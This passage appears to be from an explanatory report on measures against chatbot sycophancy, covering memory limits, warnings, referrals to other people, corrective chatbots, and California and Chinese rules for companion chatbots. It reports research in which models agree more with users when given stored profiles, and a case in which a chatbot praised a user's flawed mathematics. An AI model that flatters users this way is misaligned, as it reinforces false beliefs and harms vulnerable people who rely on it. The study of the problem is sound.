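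Limiting a chatbot's memory is meant to interrupt the gradual build-up of a story it shares with the user. Shomik Jain and colleagues tested how accumulated context affects models in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Models tended to agree more when given a stored profile of the user, by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports limiting memory, but the researchers measured the models' replies, not users' beliefs. A determined user can also get around the limit by pasting the old context into a new chat, and people with harmless projects would lose a useful feature.

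Warnings are meant to change how much weight users give to what they read, but they have done poorly so far. Labels telling people that a chatbot was sycophantic did not reduce its influence on them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as written by AI did not make them less persuasive. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, however, knowing the chatbot's habits greatly helped ideal reasoners, perhaps because they knew exactly how to discount each reply.

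A chatbot can refer users to other people, whose views it has not shaped. Referral is appropriate for someone in a crisis, and may also suit someone who has simply stopped hearing other views. It will help less if the person has learned to distrust everyone outside the chat. Trials have not measured whether referrals weaken delusions or how many users follow them up.

People who trust chatbots more than their families might accept correction more readily from another chatbot than from a relative. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. The trust that makes people vulnerable to a flattering model could therefore also help an honest one correct them. In the experiments, though, the researchers supplied a model instructed to argue against the belief. Outside an experiment, users would have to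 choose such a model themselves, and they might describe their belief in a way that invites praise, as Brooks at first did when he presented his theory to Gemini.

Governments have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship or romance. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules in December 2025. Its draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user threatens suicide, and a ban on designing such services to replace users' social lives. Rules on human-like chatbots took effect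 in China in July 2026.

These measures mainly address how long people use a companion, whether they remember it is a machine, and what happens in an emergency. A pause could help if it lets a user sleep or talk to someone else, but no published study seems to have measured whether either country's rules have changed anyone's beliefs. Neither a disclosure nor California's reminders for minors would have shown Brooks that his mathematics was wrong, since he was 47 and already knew he was talking to a program.
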